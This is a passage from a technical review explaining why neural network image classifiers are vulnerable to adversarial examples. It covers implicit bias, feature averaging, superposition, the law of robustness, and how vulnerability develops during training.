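The table compares only three networks, and gradient flow may stop at a stationary point that resembles none of them. Vardi and colleagues therefore prove that every stationary point is fragile when the training examples are nearly at right angles to one another. They take m examples of length √d in d dimensions, with a fixed share in each class, and build a single vector z in the direction of

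y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₘxₘ

which corresponds to u in the example. Subtracting z from any positive training example, or adding it to any negative one, flips the network's answer. The length of z is at most of order √(d/m), so it shrinks relative to the length of the examples as their number grows.

The proof follows from the stationarity conditions. For a positive example:

1. Every training example turns out to score exactly 1 for its own class, so the change only has to lower this example's score by a fixed amount.
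2. Each neuron with a positive output weight is a combination of training examples, with positive coefficients on the positive examples and negative coefficients on the negative ones. It therefore points partly along z, and subtracting z cannot raise its output.
3. The neurons with negative output weights point partly the other way, so subtracting z raises their inputs. Some may be silent at first, but the conditions limit how far below zero their inputs can be. A first part of the change brings them all to zero, and the rest raises their combined output by at least 2.

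The score therefore falls from 1 to −1 or below, since these neurons must be strong enough to give the negative examples scores of −1.

The argument holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights, provided that training reaches a low loss. Since z depends only on the data, the same change fools every network that satisfies the conditions. This could help explain why, as Szegedy and colleagues observed, attacks transfer between networks. However, the theorem limits the size of the dataset. It allows up to about d/3 examples if they are at exact right angles to one another, so the 100 centres qualify easily, but only about √d if the examples are random.

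In experiments, Vardi and colleagues went well past that limit, training on as many as d^1.5 randomly labeled points drawn at random from a sphere in d dimensions, with d up to 1,000. In each dataset, at least 92% of the examples had scores within 10% of the lowest. A change along a single direction, much shorter than √d, was still enough to flip the network's classification of all of these examples. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. But a network trained on random labels can't learn anything that applies to new inputs, and both the theorem and the experiments measure robustness only on training examples.

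Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extend the result to new inputs. In their model, each input is one of k cluster centres plus random noise, and the cluster determines the label. They prove that, given enough examples to include every cluster, any stationary point classifies almost all new inputs correctly, but one fixed change, of length at most of order √(d/k), flips almost all of those answers. A network with one neuron per cluster and suitable biases would withstand changes of √d/8.

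The same implicit bias gives networks high clean accuracy but low robust accuracy. Frei and colleagues compare such networks with a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. When the clusters are tight, both classify new inputs accurately, but fooling the nearest-example classifier takes a change of order √d. They suggest that the trained network, despite its nonlinear neurons, is sensitive to changes along all k cluster centres at once, much like the linear rule based on u.

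The theorem's conditions are strict at realistic sizes. In 10,000 dimensions, with noise of 0.01 in each input value, they allow at most 26 clusters. With noise of 1 they allow none, so the theorem would need more dimensions to apply.

### Feature averaging

The stationarity conditions show that the network is fragile, but they don't identify the function it has learned. Li and colleagues track gradient descent from the start and show that it approaches the two-neuron solution in the first row of the table. They call this feature averaging.

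Their data again consist of k clusters, whose centres are at right angles to one another and lie √d from the origin. Each input value has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The training labels give only each example's class, positive or negative, and not its cluster. The network has two layers. Half of its neurons count towards the positive class and half towards the negative, with output weights that are equal in size and stay fixed. Gradient descent trains the first layer, starting from very small random weights.

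After a finite number of steps, the weights of every positive neuron are close to

λ (μ₁ + μ₂ + … ) / d

where the sum runs over all the positive centres and λ is a number that depends on the time. The negative neurons do the same with the negative centres. The network may have many neurons, but it computes almost the same function as a network with two.

Min and Vidal (2024) had conjectured this outcome in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, and their analysis suggests why it happens. While the weights are tiny, all the scores are near zero, so every training example exerts about the same pull. An active ReLU neuron also has a constant slope, so an example pulls just as hard on a neuron that barely points towards it as on one that points straight at it. A positive neuron that responds to several positive clusters is therefore pulled equally towards all of them and turns towards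 their average.

With the 100 centres, and ignoring noise and biases, the averaged network's positive neuron sums the products of the input with the 50 positive centres, and its negative neuron does the same with the 50 negative ones. At a positive centre, the positive neuron outputs 10,000 and the negative neuron outputs 0. Subtracting 1% of every positive centre from this input and adding 1% of every negative centre makes 100 changes, each of length 1. They are at right angles to each other, so the total change has length √100 = 10. The positive neuron's output falls by 100 for each of the 50 positive centres, to 5,000, and the negative neuron's output rises by 100 for each of the 50 negative centres, also to 5,000. The classes are then tied, and any longer change in the same direction flips the answer.

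In general, the averaged network fails at a perturbation of size √(d/k), while the best possible classifier withstands perturbations up to √(d/2). The second threshold is √(k/2) times larger, or about 7 times for 100 clusters. The more distinct features the network averages, the more fragile it becomes, because an attacker can change all of them slightly at once.

The theorem about training does not cover this example because it requires d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, which suggests roughly 10²⁰ dimensions for 100 clusters. Li and colleagues say they chose such conditions to keep the calculations manageable and that looser ones may suffice. In a simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, far outside these conditions, the neurons still learned the averages.

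### Labels for each cluster

With two-class labels, a positive neuron lowers the loss by responding to any positive cluster. Li and colleagues remove this incentive by labelling each example with its cluster. They train a network with k outputs, one per cluster, using cross-entropy. A neuron that belongs to the output for cluster 1 now raises the loss if it responds to cluster 2, even when both clusters are positive.

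They prove that each neuron then converges to the direction of a single centre. To get a two-class answer, they convert the scores into probabilities and subtract the negative clusters' total probability from the positive clusters' total. The resulting classifier withstands changes of order √d, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

Separate neurons would not be enough by themselves, since the network with one neuron per centre and no bias fails at 14. Robustness also depends on the conversion into probabilities, which uses exponentials to suppress weak responses. Suppose the correct cluster has a score of 20 and an attacker raises 50 others to 2. The others sum to 100, which is more than 20. After exponentiation, they total about 370, while the correct cluster has about 485 million.

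A network can fit the cluster labels and still be fragile. Li and colleagues construct one in which the neuron for each cluster responds to its own centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. This network identifies the clusters correctly and has almost no loss, but in the example with 100 centres, a change of length 20 is enough to flip its two-class prediction. The remedy works because the implicit bias of gradient descent, which is harmful with two-class labels, leads it to the separated solution when it is given cluster labels.

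Providing cluster labels also requires knowing the clusters. In the model, the clusters are part of how the data is defined, but a photograph of a cat has no obvious list of orthogonal features. Labels for the parts of an object could be a substitute.

### A changed activation function

Min and Vidal keep the two-class labels and change how each neuron responds to its input. A neuron in their network, which they call pReLU, outputs

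max(0, w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

With p = 1, this is an ordinary ReLU neuron without a bias. For inputs of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ordinary output by (cos θ)^(p − 1), where θ is the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. The neuron then responds strongly only to inputs that point in nearly the same direction as its weights.

This changes how strongly each centre pulls on a neuron early in training. Take a neuron whose cosine is 0.8 with one positive centre and 0.6 with another. With p = 1, both centres pull equally, so the neuron turns towards their average. With p = 3, each pull is proportional to the squared cosine, so the ratio of the pulls is 0.64 to 0.36, or about 1.8. The ratio of the cosines is only 0.8 to 0.6, or about 1.3, so the neuron turns further towards the closer centre. The imbalance grows until the neuron points almost entirely at that centre. With p = 2, the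 pulls have the same ratio as the cosines, so the neuron has no tendency to turn either way.

A larger p also weakens the attack on the trained network. Fifty negative neurons with responses of 0.1 add up to 5, but cubing each response reduces the total to 0.05. For k centres of length 1, Min and Vidal prove that the averaged classifier fails at changes slightly longer than 1/√k, while a classifier with one pReLU neuron per centre and p of at least 2 withstands changes up to nearly √2/2. For the 100 centres of length 100, these lengths are again 10 and 71.

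These results were for classifiers they had built by hand. In 2024 they could only conjecture that training would find the robust one, a conjecture they supported with a partial analysis and simulations on ten clusters. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) then proved the conjecture for p above 2. The proof uses the squared loss instead of cross-entropy and assumes equal numbers of examples from each cluster, little variation within each cluster, and small starting weights that meet some further conditions.

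So for this kind of data, ordinary training without adversarial examples can produce a network that is almost as robust as possible. The ReLU network's fragility is therefore hard to attribute to the data, since both networks learn from the same examples and labels.

### Depth, training time and real images

The theorems cover two-layer networks, but the problem does not seem to disappear with more layers. Min and Vidal trained several networks on 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions. A four-layer ReLU network, a two-layer network with the tanh activation function and a linear classifier were all fragile. Only the pReLU network came close to the best possible robustness. The theorem on margin maximisation does not apply to ResNets, because their shortcut connections make them non-homogeneous. Vardi describes the implicit bias of non-homogeneous networks as poorly understood. Optimisers other than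 gradient descent can also have a different implicit bias.

Training time is a more serious limitation, because margin maximisation describes where the weights go after infinitely many steps. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) shows how slow convergence can be, even when it leads to a robust solution. Its example has two training points, at −1 and +1 on a line, and a network with two neurons. The most robust threshold between the classes is 0, and gradient descent approaches it. But for almost all starting weights, the distance from 0 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance reached at 1,000 steps takes until about step 1,000,000.

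Convergence is slow because the numerator in the formula for the threshold approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only as fast as ln t. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove this rate only for this small network, but they argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster.

A network in ordinary use may therefore stop training long before it gets close to a stationary point. To get close to one, Vardi and colleagues kept increasing the step size until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. Proving that the limit is fragile doesn't show that a normally trained network is fragile for the same reason, and proving it robust gives little assurance in practice. The feature-averaging result is stronger in this respect because it holds after a finite number of steps, but it assumes small starting weights and many more dimensions than clusters.

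Li and colleagues tested on real images whether finer labels improve robustness. The two-class task was to separate odd digits from even ones in MNIST, and the first five classes from the last five in CIFAR-10. They trained ResNets on either the two-class labels or the original ten, and converted the ten outputs into a two-class answer. On both datasets, the networks trained on ten labels had higher robust accuracy under PGD as the l2 budget grew. This supports the prediction about labels, although PGD alone may overstate robustness.

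They also looked for averaging inside a network trained on CIFAR-10. With two-class labels, each neuron lined up about equally with all five classes on its side, while with ten labels it lined up mostly with one. But they had replaced only the last layer of an already trained network, and they measured the class centres in its internal features. The experiment therefore shows that averaging can occur once a network has sorted images into clusters, but it didn't test whether averaging also occurs between the pixels and those features.

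Min and Vidal tested pReLU on the odd-and-even task with MNIST, using ordinary starting weights instead of very small ones. As p rose, so did accuracy under a self-adjusting l-infinity version of the PGD attack, and clean accuracy rose slightly too. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the improvement cannot come from the exact mechanism in the theory. Min and Vidal suggest that a larger p preserves more varied internal features. Networks with larger p were also more robust on the ordinary ten-digit task, which has no hidden clusters of the kind the theory assumes. Min and Vidal also merged the 256 classes of Caltech256, a set of photographs, into ten arbitrary groups and used a pretrained network to turn the photographs into features. pReLU networks trained on those features again became more accurate and more robust as p rose.

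The theory predicts only a modest gain from separating ten classes. With k = 10, the ratio √(k/2) is about 2.2, so averaging ten class centres would roughly halve the distance to the decision boundary. Real image classifiers are much more fragile than that. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks learn from all ten labels and still lose all their accuracy to small attacks. If feature averaging is the main cause, networks must also be averaging many finer features within each class. Li and colleagues similarly conjecture that networks combine many localised, meaningful features into one that is predictive but fragile. Experiments that separate only whole classes are too coarse to test this.

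## How limited capacity makes features overlap

Feature averaging occurs even in networks with plenty of neurons, because gradient descent can fit two-class labels without separating the features. Real networks may also lack the capacity to keep features separate, since an image has far more potentially useful features than a layer has neurons. The layer can represent the extra features only if their directions overlap. Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called superposition.

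The idea assumes that networks represent features as directions. A layer with m neurons outputs m numbers, and a feature such as a floppy ear corresponds to an arrow in m-dimensional space. When the ear is present, the layer adds its arrow to the output. Later layers read the feature by taking the dot product of the output with the arrow. At most m arrows can all be at right angles to one another. If the layer represents more than m features, the reading of one feature includes a little of the others, which researchers call interference.

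### Why training produces overlap

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze n features through m dimensions and then recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the feature values, column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the arrow for feature i, and b contains the output biases. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

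Without the ReLU, and with equally important features, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum falls as more features get an arrow of length 1, and the second rises as arrows overlap. Elhage and colleagues note that in this linear case, overlap never lowers the first sum by more than it raises the second, so the network stores only the m most important features.

The ReLU reduces the error caused by overlap when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present. If only one feature is present, the ReLU sets any negative reading for an absent feature to zero, so that reading adds no error. A negative bias can remove small positive readings too. In one experiment with five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense features stored only the two most important ones. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two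 pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, with the arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

### The pentagon

If five arrows of length 1 are spaced 72 degrees apart, the dot product of any two is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the other pairs.

Suppose only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1. The reading for its neighbour, feature 2, rises to 0.31 although feature 2 is absent. A bias of −0.35 lowers this reading below zero, so the ReLU outputs zero. The bias also reduces feature 1's reading from 1 to 0.65, which adds some error.

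Suppose features 1 and 3 are both present. Each adds 0.31 to the reading for feature 2, which lies between them, for a total of 0.62, or 0.27 after the bias. Features 1 and 3 also lower each other's readings by 0.81, which leaves each at 1 − 0.81 − 0.35 = −0.16. The output shows only feature 2, which is absent, and misses the two features that are present.

Training leaves this failure in place because it rarely occurs. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, the two neighbours of feature 2 occur together in only one input in 10,000. If every present feature has a value of 1, the pentagon's average squared error is about 0.007, compared with about 0.030 for a network that stores two features properly and always outputs the average value for the other three. But if each feature is present half the time, overlap gives the larger error, with 1.52 for the pentagon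 and 0.75 for the other network.

An attacker can choose the rare combination. Small changes spread over several features also do more damage than they would without overlap. Before the bias, the reading for feature 1 is

x₁ + 0.31x₂ − 0.81x₃ − 0.81x₄ + 0.31x₅

If the feature had a dimension to itself, the sum would be just x₁. The sum's weight vector has length √2.5, or about 1.58, so an l2 change of size ε can move the sum by about 1.58ε. For n arrows of length 1 spread evenly over m dimensions, the weight vector has length √(n/m). So as long as the ReLU stays active, the squared error an attacker can cause grows in proportion to the number of features per dimension.

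Elhage and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained networks. They allowed l2 changes to the input of up to 10% of the average input norm. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. More data would not have removed the weakness, because overlap is the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. But they hesitated to guess how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

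### Interventions in toy networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Sparser data produced more superposition, and vulnerability rose with it. Under attacks calculated directly from W, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Under one-step gradient attacks, vulnerability dipped where the arrows formed opposite pairs, so the features' arrangement seems to matter as well as their number.

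Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, which could affect vulnerability by itself. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, since sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs for an attacker to use. They also tested whether making networks more robust reduces overlap, by training them on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. The mixed training reduced the number of features per dimension, and a network with ordinary training had about twice the average interference of its robust counterpart.

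*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification task whose correct answer can still be computed after an attack. Each input has k groups of numbers, and the label is the group with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input to m dimensions and then outputs k scores. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing which group has the largest total.

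When m equalled k, the network learned class directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempted attacks all failed at every budget tested. With fewer dimensions than classes, robust accuracy dropped sharply under an l2 budget of 0.2:

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
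| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per dimension, robust accuracy may be below 100% because inputs the network misclassified before any attack also count as errors. Adding classes also makes the task harder, but that cannot explain the whole decline, because robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions and only 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions.

Stevinson and colleagues also compared the changes found by PGD with the best attack predicted from the overlaps. The cosine between the two directions was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and PGD follows gradients whether or not the classes overlap. In a better test, they forced one class direction to stay at right angles to the rest. Attacks between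 the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged.

### Why attacks transfer

In this task, the best attack depends only on the dot products between arrows. Rotating all the arrows together leaves the dot products unchanged, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks.

Stevinson and colleagues found that correlations in the training data determine how similarly different networks arrange their features. When features occurred independently, networks with different starting weights arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When classes tended to occur in fixed pairs, 33% transferred. When each class tended to occur with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

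Ilyas and colleagues had proposed that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks learn the same fragile features. In these experiments, the networks learned the same classes under all three conditions, yet transfer ranged from 5% to 98%. High transfer therefore required the networks to arrange their features in the same way as well as share them.

### Evidence from image classifiers

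The evidence from real image classifiers is mostly correlational. Nobody has a full list of the features in such a network, so researchers cannot directly measure how many share each dimension. Gorton and Lewis also could not change superposition in a real network to see whether robustness changed.

Sparse autoencoders offer an indirect way to measure superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features, chosen from a much larger dictionary. It should make larger errors when more features share the layer. Autoencoders trained on adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks made smaller errors than those trained on an ordinary one, so adversarial training may have reduced superposition. This doesn't show that superposition made the ordinary network vulnerable, because adversarial training might simplify a layer's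 output in some other way.

Gorton and Lewis also counted the active features in the ordinary network. In the last group of layers, a clean image activated 126 features on average. Images attacked with the one-step sign method activated only 128, while those attacked with PGD activated 351. Interference could explain the increase under PGD, but so could the autoencoder's unfamiliarity with attacked images.

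Stevinson and colleagues came closer to an intervention by training vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack on CIFAR-10, they took the eight classes that were neither the original answer nor the new one, and compared the change in each class's score with the overlap between that class's direction and the direction of the attack. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

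They saw a similar pattern without a narrow layer when they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the layer's output fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) also found that weight decay changes the degree of superposition in toy models.

These correlations show which scores change together during an attack. Part of the pattern is built in, since ten scores computed from the same two numbers cannot change independently. Whether overlap makes the images easier to attack is a separate question, and the accuracy figures suggest that overlap in this layer hardly matters:

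| Dimensions before the class scores | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Going from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Of the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, about 20% were still classified correctly afterward with two dimensions and 15% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues interpret the small change in robust accuracy as evidence that the vulnerability does not simply come from reduced capacity. But it also means that removing most of the overlap between classes gave almost no protection. Overlap among finer features in earlier layers could still be important, and this experiment did not control it. The researchers conclude that superposition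 is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, and their evidence that it is sufficient comes from the toy task.

### Overlap and fragile data patterns

Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to patterns in the data, while the superposition account is that fragility comes from how a network stores those patterns. Either can cause fragility without the other. The earlier classifier with two normally distributed inputs had only one output and did not need to share dimensions, yet an l2 change of 0.2 was enough to make it misclassify inputs. In the task with group totals, a network with enough dimensions withstood every attack, so the data did not make fragility unavoidable.

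The two causes can also combine in a single attack. The most efficient way to raise the reading for feature 1 in the pentagon is to change each input in proportion to its weight. Feature 1 then accounts for 1/2.5, or 40%, of the squared length of the change, and the other four features account for 60%. With 100 features spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the target feature's share is 20%.

The part of the change that goes to the target feature is a weak but real instance of that feature, so a new network could learn from it. This could explain why networks trained on the relabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues did well on ordinary photographs. The rest of the change depends on how one network arranges its features, so attacks that rely on it may resemble the ones Nakkiran designed not to transfer to other networks.

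Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes a more direct link, in which adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. Elimadi used the same toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, multiplying 30 randomly chosen features by 6.0 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

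The weak features were easy to attack. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the attacker's budget was roughly 1, about five times the value of a weak feature. But the network's task was to reproduce its input, so ignoring a weak feature produced a squared error (6.0/0.2)² = 900 times smaller than ignoring a strong one. Adversarial training may have dropped the weak features partly because storing them barely reduced the error. The non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, are useful for predicting labels, which this task doesn't have. Elimadi acknowledges that the experiment only approximates the original distinction.

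The two accounts differ on whether larger networks should be less vulnerable to adversarial examples. Extra dimensions would reduce overlap between features, but a larger network could still rely on any fragile pattern that predicts the label.

### The law of robustness

A theorem relating a network's number of parameters (weights and biases) to its Lipschitz constant also suggests that a network's size affects its vulnerability to attack, though the theorem does not involve features. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. If a network's Lipschitz constant is small, a small attack can change its output only slightly.

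Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training examples with d input values each and a network with p parameters. If the labels are partly random and the network fits them more closely than the noise should allow, then its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

√(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels and one million parameters, nd/p is about 47, and its square root is about 6.9. Getting the expression down to 1 would take about 47 million parameters, even though 60,000 can be enough just to fit that many labels.

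The proof is easiest to follow with labels of +1 and −1 assigned at random:

1. Fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. In many dimensions, a function that changes slowly is close to its average on almost all inputs, so it cannot often be near +1 and also often be near −1.
2. The probability that it fits all n labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. Among N such functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most N times as large.
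4. A network with p parameters can compute roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. A good fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least of order nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

The first step requires isoperimetry, the property that slowly changing functions are nearly constant over the data distribution. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property, and Bubeck and Sellke also allow mixtures of such distributions. Without this assumption, Wu, Huang and Zhang obtained a bound of order √(n/p) in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), which is only about 0.24 for the same images and network.

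The fourth step requires that small changes to the parameters have a limited effect on the function and that the parameters are not enormous. Networks with three layers and unlimited weights can violate the law. Shmalo proved the law for two-layer networks with arbitrary weights, up to one logarithmic factor, in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026).

The 6.9 figure is useful mainly for showing how the quantities scale. Peter (2026) works out explicit constants in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, including a factor of 1/512. For Gaussian inputs of the same size, this puts the proven bound below 0.014, which is too low to rule out any useful classifier. Peter did not try to optimise the constants, so the true minimum may be much higher.

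The number of pixels probably also overstates the dimension of real images, since pixels vary together. Bubeck and Sellke suggest an effective dimension of 15 to 150 for MNIST, which lowers the earlier figure of 6.9 to between about 1 and 3. They estimate that a robust network needs 1 million to 10 million parameters for MNIST and 10 billion to 100 billion for ImageNet. The ImageNet estimate is well above the size of the robust networks of 2021. In MNIST experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison with these experiments highly speculative, partly because their theorem uses the l2 norm and the experiments used l-infinity attacks.

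A large Lipschitz constant means only that the function is steep somewhere. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data and still have an extremely small average squared gradient, so the law does not show that typical inputs are easy to attack. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg et al., 2026) addresses average robustness. According to Peter's summary, if a classifier fits n examples, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary is at most of order p/(n√d). Here p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers training can choose from, and p must be at least n.

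Both results imply that robustness requires capacity, but neither shows that capacity is enough. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one kind of model, with a fixed random first layer, stays fragile no matter how many parameters it has. The networks studied by Vardi and colleagues also gained almost no robustness from extra width. Extra parameters allow a smoother fit, but gradient descent may not find it.

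The law also applies only after a network has begun to fit the noise in its labels. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training before then could avoid the need for a larger network. Nakkiran's network, trained on black and white images, followed this pattern and became fragile only as it fitted the wrong labels.

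## When vulnerability appears during a training run

Researchers find out when a network becomes vulnerable by saving checkpoints during training and attacking each one. Testing only the finished version of Nakkiran's network would have missed its robust early stage.

### Measuring the same quantity at every checkpoint

Checkpoints are comparable only if the attack, the budget and the test images stay the same. The choice of measure also matters, because robust accuracy at a given budget and the distance from an image to the decision boundary depend only on the network's decisions, while the loss and its gradient also depend on the scale of the scores, which usually grows during training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the network's decisions unchanged but alters the cross-entropy, and therefore how much an attack increases it.

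Doubling the weights w of a linear classifier changes the length of its loss gradient but not an image's distance to the decision boundary. If the correct class has a score of s, the gradient's length is ‖w‖/(1 + eˢ) and the distance is |s|/‖w‖. Doubling the weights also doubles s, so the distance stays the same. For a correctly classified image with s = 2, the gradient's length falls from 0.12 to 0.04 times the original ‖w‖. For a misclassified image with s = −2, it rises from 0.88 to 1.96 times the original ‖w‖.

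This affects how to interpret a result from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who found that gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images as training went on. They suggest that networks revert to the properties of their random starting weights away from the training data. But growing scores could produce part of this pattern, since a trained network makes most of its mistakes on test images.

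Large scores can also leave PGD without a gradient to follow, as Croce and Hein showed. A late checkpoint may then look robust only because the attack has stopped working. The test therefore needs an attack that is unaffected by the scale of the scores, such as one of those in AutoAttack.

### The first training steps

Networks begin to share weaknesses before they can do their task. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) trained pairs of networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. The networks in each pair started from different random weights and saw the training images in a different order. After every step, BenShmuel computed the direction of attack on each network for about 100 test images and measured the angle between the two.

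Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and so were the attack directions of two fully connected networks before training. After a single training step on 128 images, the average angle between their attack directions was below 40 degrees. Both networks still had an accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. One network's accuracy began to improve at the third step and the other's at the tenth.

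The first layer explains this. A gradient descent step changes each first-layer neuron's weights by a weighted sum of the images in the batch. Photographs share features such as large areas of even brightness, so these sums probably have a component in common whichever images are in the batch. BenShmuel found average angles of 73 to 76 degrees between these weight changes, both within a network and between networks. An attack direction combines many neurons, which strengthens the component they share. For example, if ten vectors from one network and ten from another are all 75 degrees apart, the two networks' sums are only 39 degrees apart.

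The effect was stronger with Adam, a widely used optimiser, than with plain gradient descent. Adam's first step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, even when that weight's gradient is tiny, so the shared component soon becomes larger than the random starting weights.

These angles do not show that attacks already transfer at this stage. BenShmuel ignored the sign of the correlation by subtracting any angle above 90 degrees from 180. Two directions recorded as 40 degrees apart may therefore be 140 degrees apart, in which case an attack on one network would push the other toward the correct answer. An accuracy of 50% also does not prove that the networks had learned nothing. A network that labels every image "cat" has 50% accuracy, even if it already gives higher "cat" scores to cats than to dogs.

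BenShmuel suggests that early alignment may affect the rest of training. If so, adversarial examples may transfer between trained networks partly because of what photographs have in common, and not only because of the predictive features that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

### Robust features first

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, studied which features a network learns first. Their theory covers extremely wide networks trained in small steps. The weights of such a network move so little that its score f changes almost linearly with them. Training then depends on a fixed function of two images, called the neural tangent kernel:

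Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. The kernel measures how much a training step on image x′ moves the score of image x. Its values for all pairs of training images form a matrix, and each eigenvector of this matrix corresponds to a feature. By time t, with learning rate η, training has learned a fraction

1 − exp(−ηλᵢt)

of feature i, where λᵢ is the eigenvalue. By the time it has learned 95% of one feature, it has learned only 3% of a feature whose eigenvalue is 100 times smaller.

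Tsilivis and Kempe checked how well each feature predicts the label by itself, with and without an attack. The robust features mostly had the largest eigenvalues, so wide networks learn them early. The networks learn useful but fragile features later, which raises accuracy but lowers robustness.

The earlier example with two normally distributed inputs shows how this can happen. The second input was the better predictor but also the easier one to reverse. Suppose a linear classifier starts with zero weights and gradient descent minimises its squared error with a step size of 0.1:

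| Steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 85.0% | 79.5% |
| 300 | 90.3% | 74.1% |
| 1,000 | 96.7% | 46.7% |
| 3,000 | 98.7% | 13.6% |
| 10,000 | 98.7% | 9.0% |

The second input's values are small, so its weight grows slowly. The input is also fragile because its values are small compared with the attacker's budget. Between steps 1,000 and 3,000, clean accuracy rises by 2 percentage points while robust accuracy falls by 33.

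Tsilivis and Kempe can calculate an attack for any moment of training from the kernel and the training data, without the network's weights. These attacks also fool real networks that are wide and trained in small steps. Networks in ordinary use are trained in larger steps, and their kernels change substantially during training, so the theory may not predict the order in which they learn features. Tsilivis and Kempe also found that keeping only the robust features of an ordinary network was not enough to make it robust. Stopping training before the network learns the fragile features may therefore help less on real images than it does in the example.

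### Late growth of vulnerability

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed that convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 lost robustness late in training. The error rate on test images fell throughout training, but the cross-entropy on those images rose from about epoch 40 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Vulnerability, the share of images for which an attack could change the network's answer, closely followed the cross-entropy. The gradients grew much larger as accuracy rose by its last few points.

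Cross-entropy can rise while the error rate falls because it penalizes mistakes more heavily when the network is more confident in them. Suppose a two-class network gets 90 of 100 test images right, each with a score of 3 for the correct class, and the other ten wrong, each with a score of −1. The average loss is 0.175. Further training triples the size of every score and corrects two mistakes. The error rate falls from 10% to 8%, but the average loss rises to 0.244 because the loss on each remaining mistake has grown from 1.31 to 3.05.

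Larger scores alone cannot explain the increase in vulnerability, since they don't change which images an attacker could make the network misclassify. If anything, they would have made the attack less effective. So the decision boundary must have moved closer to some of the test images.

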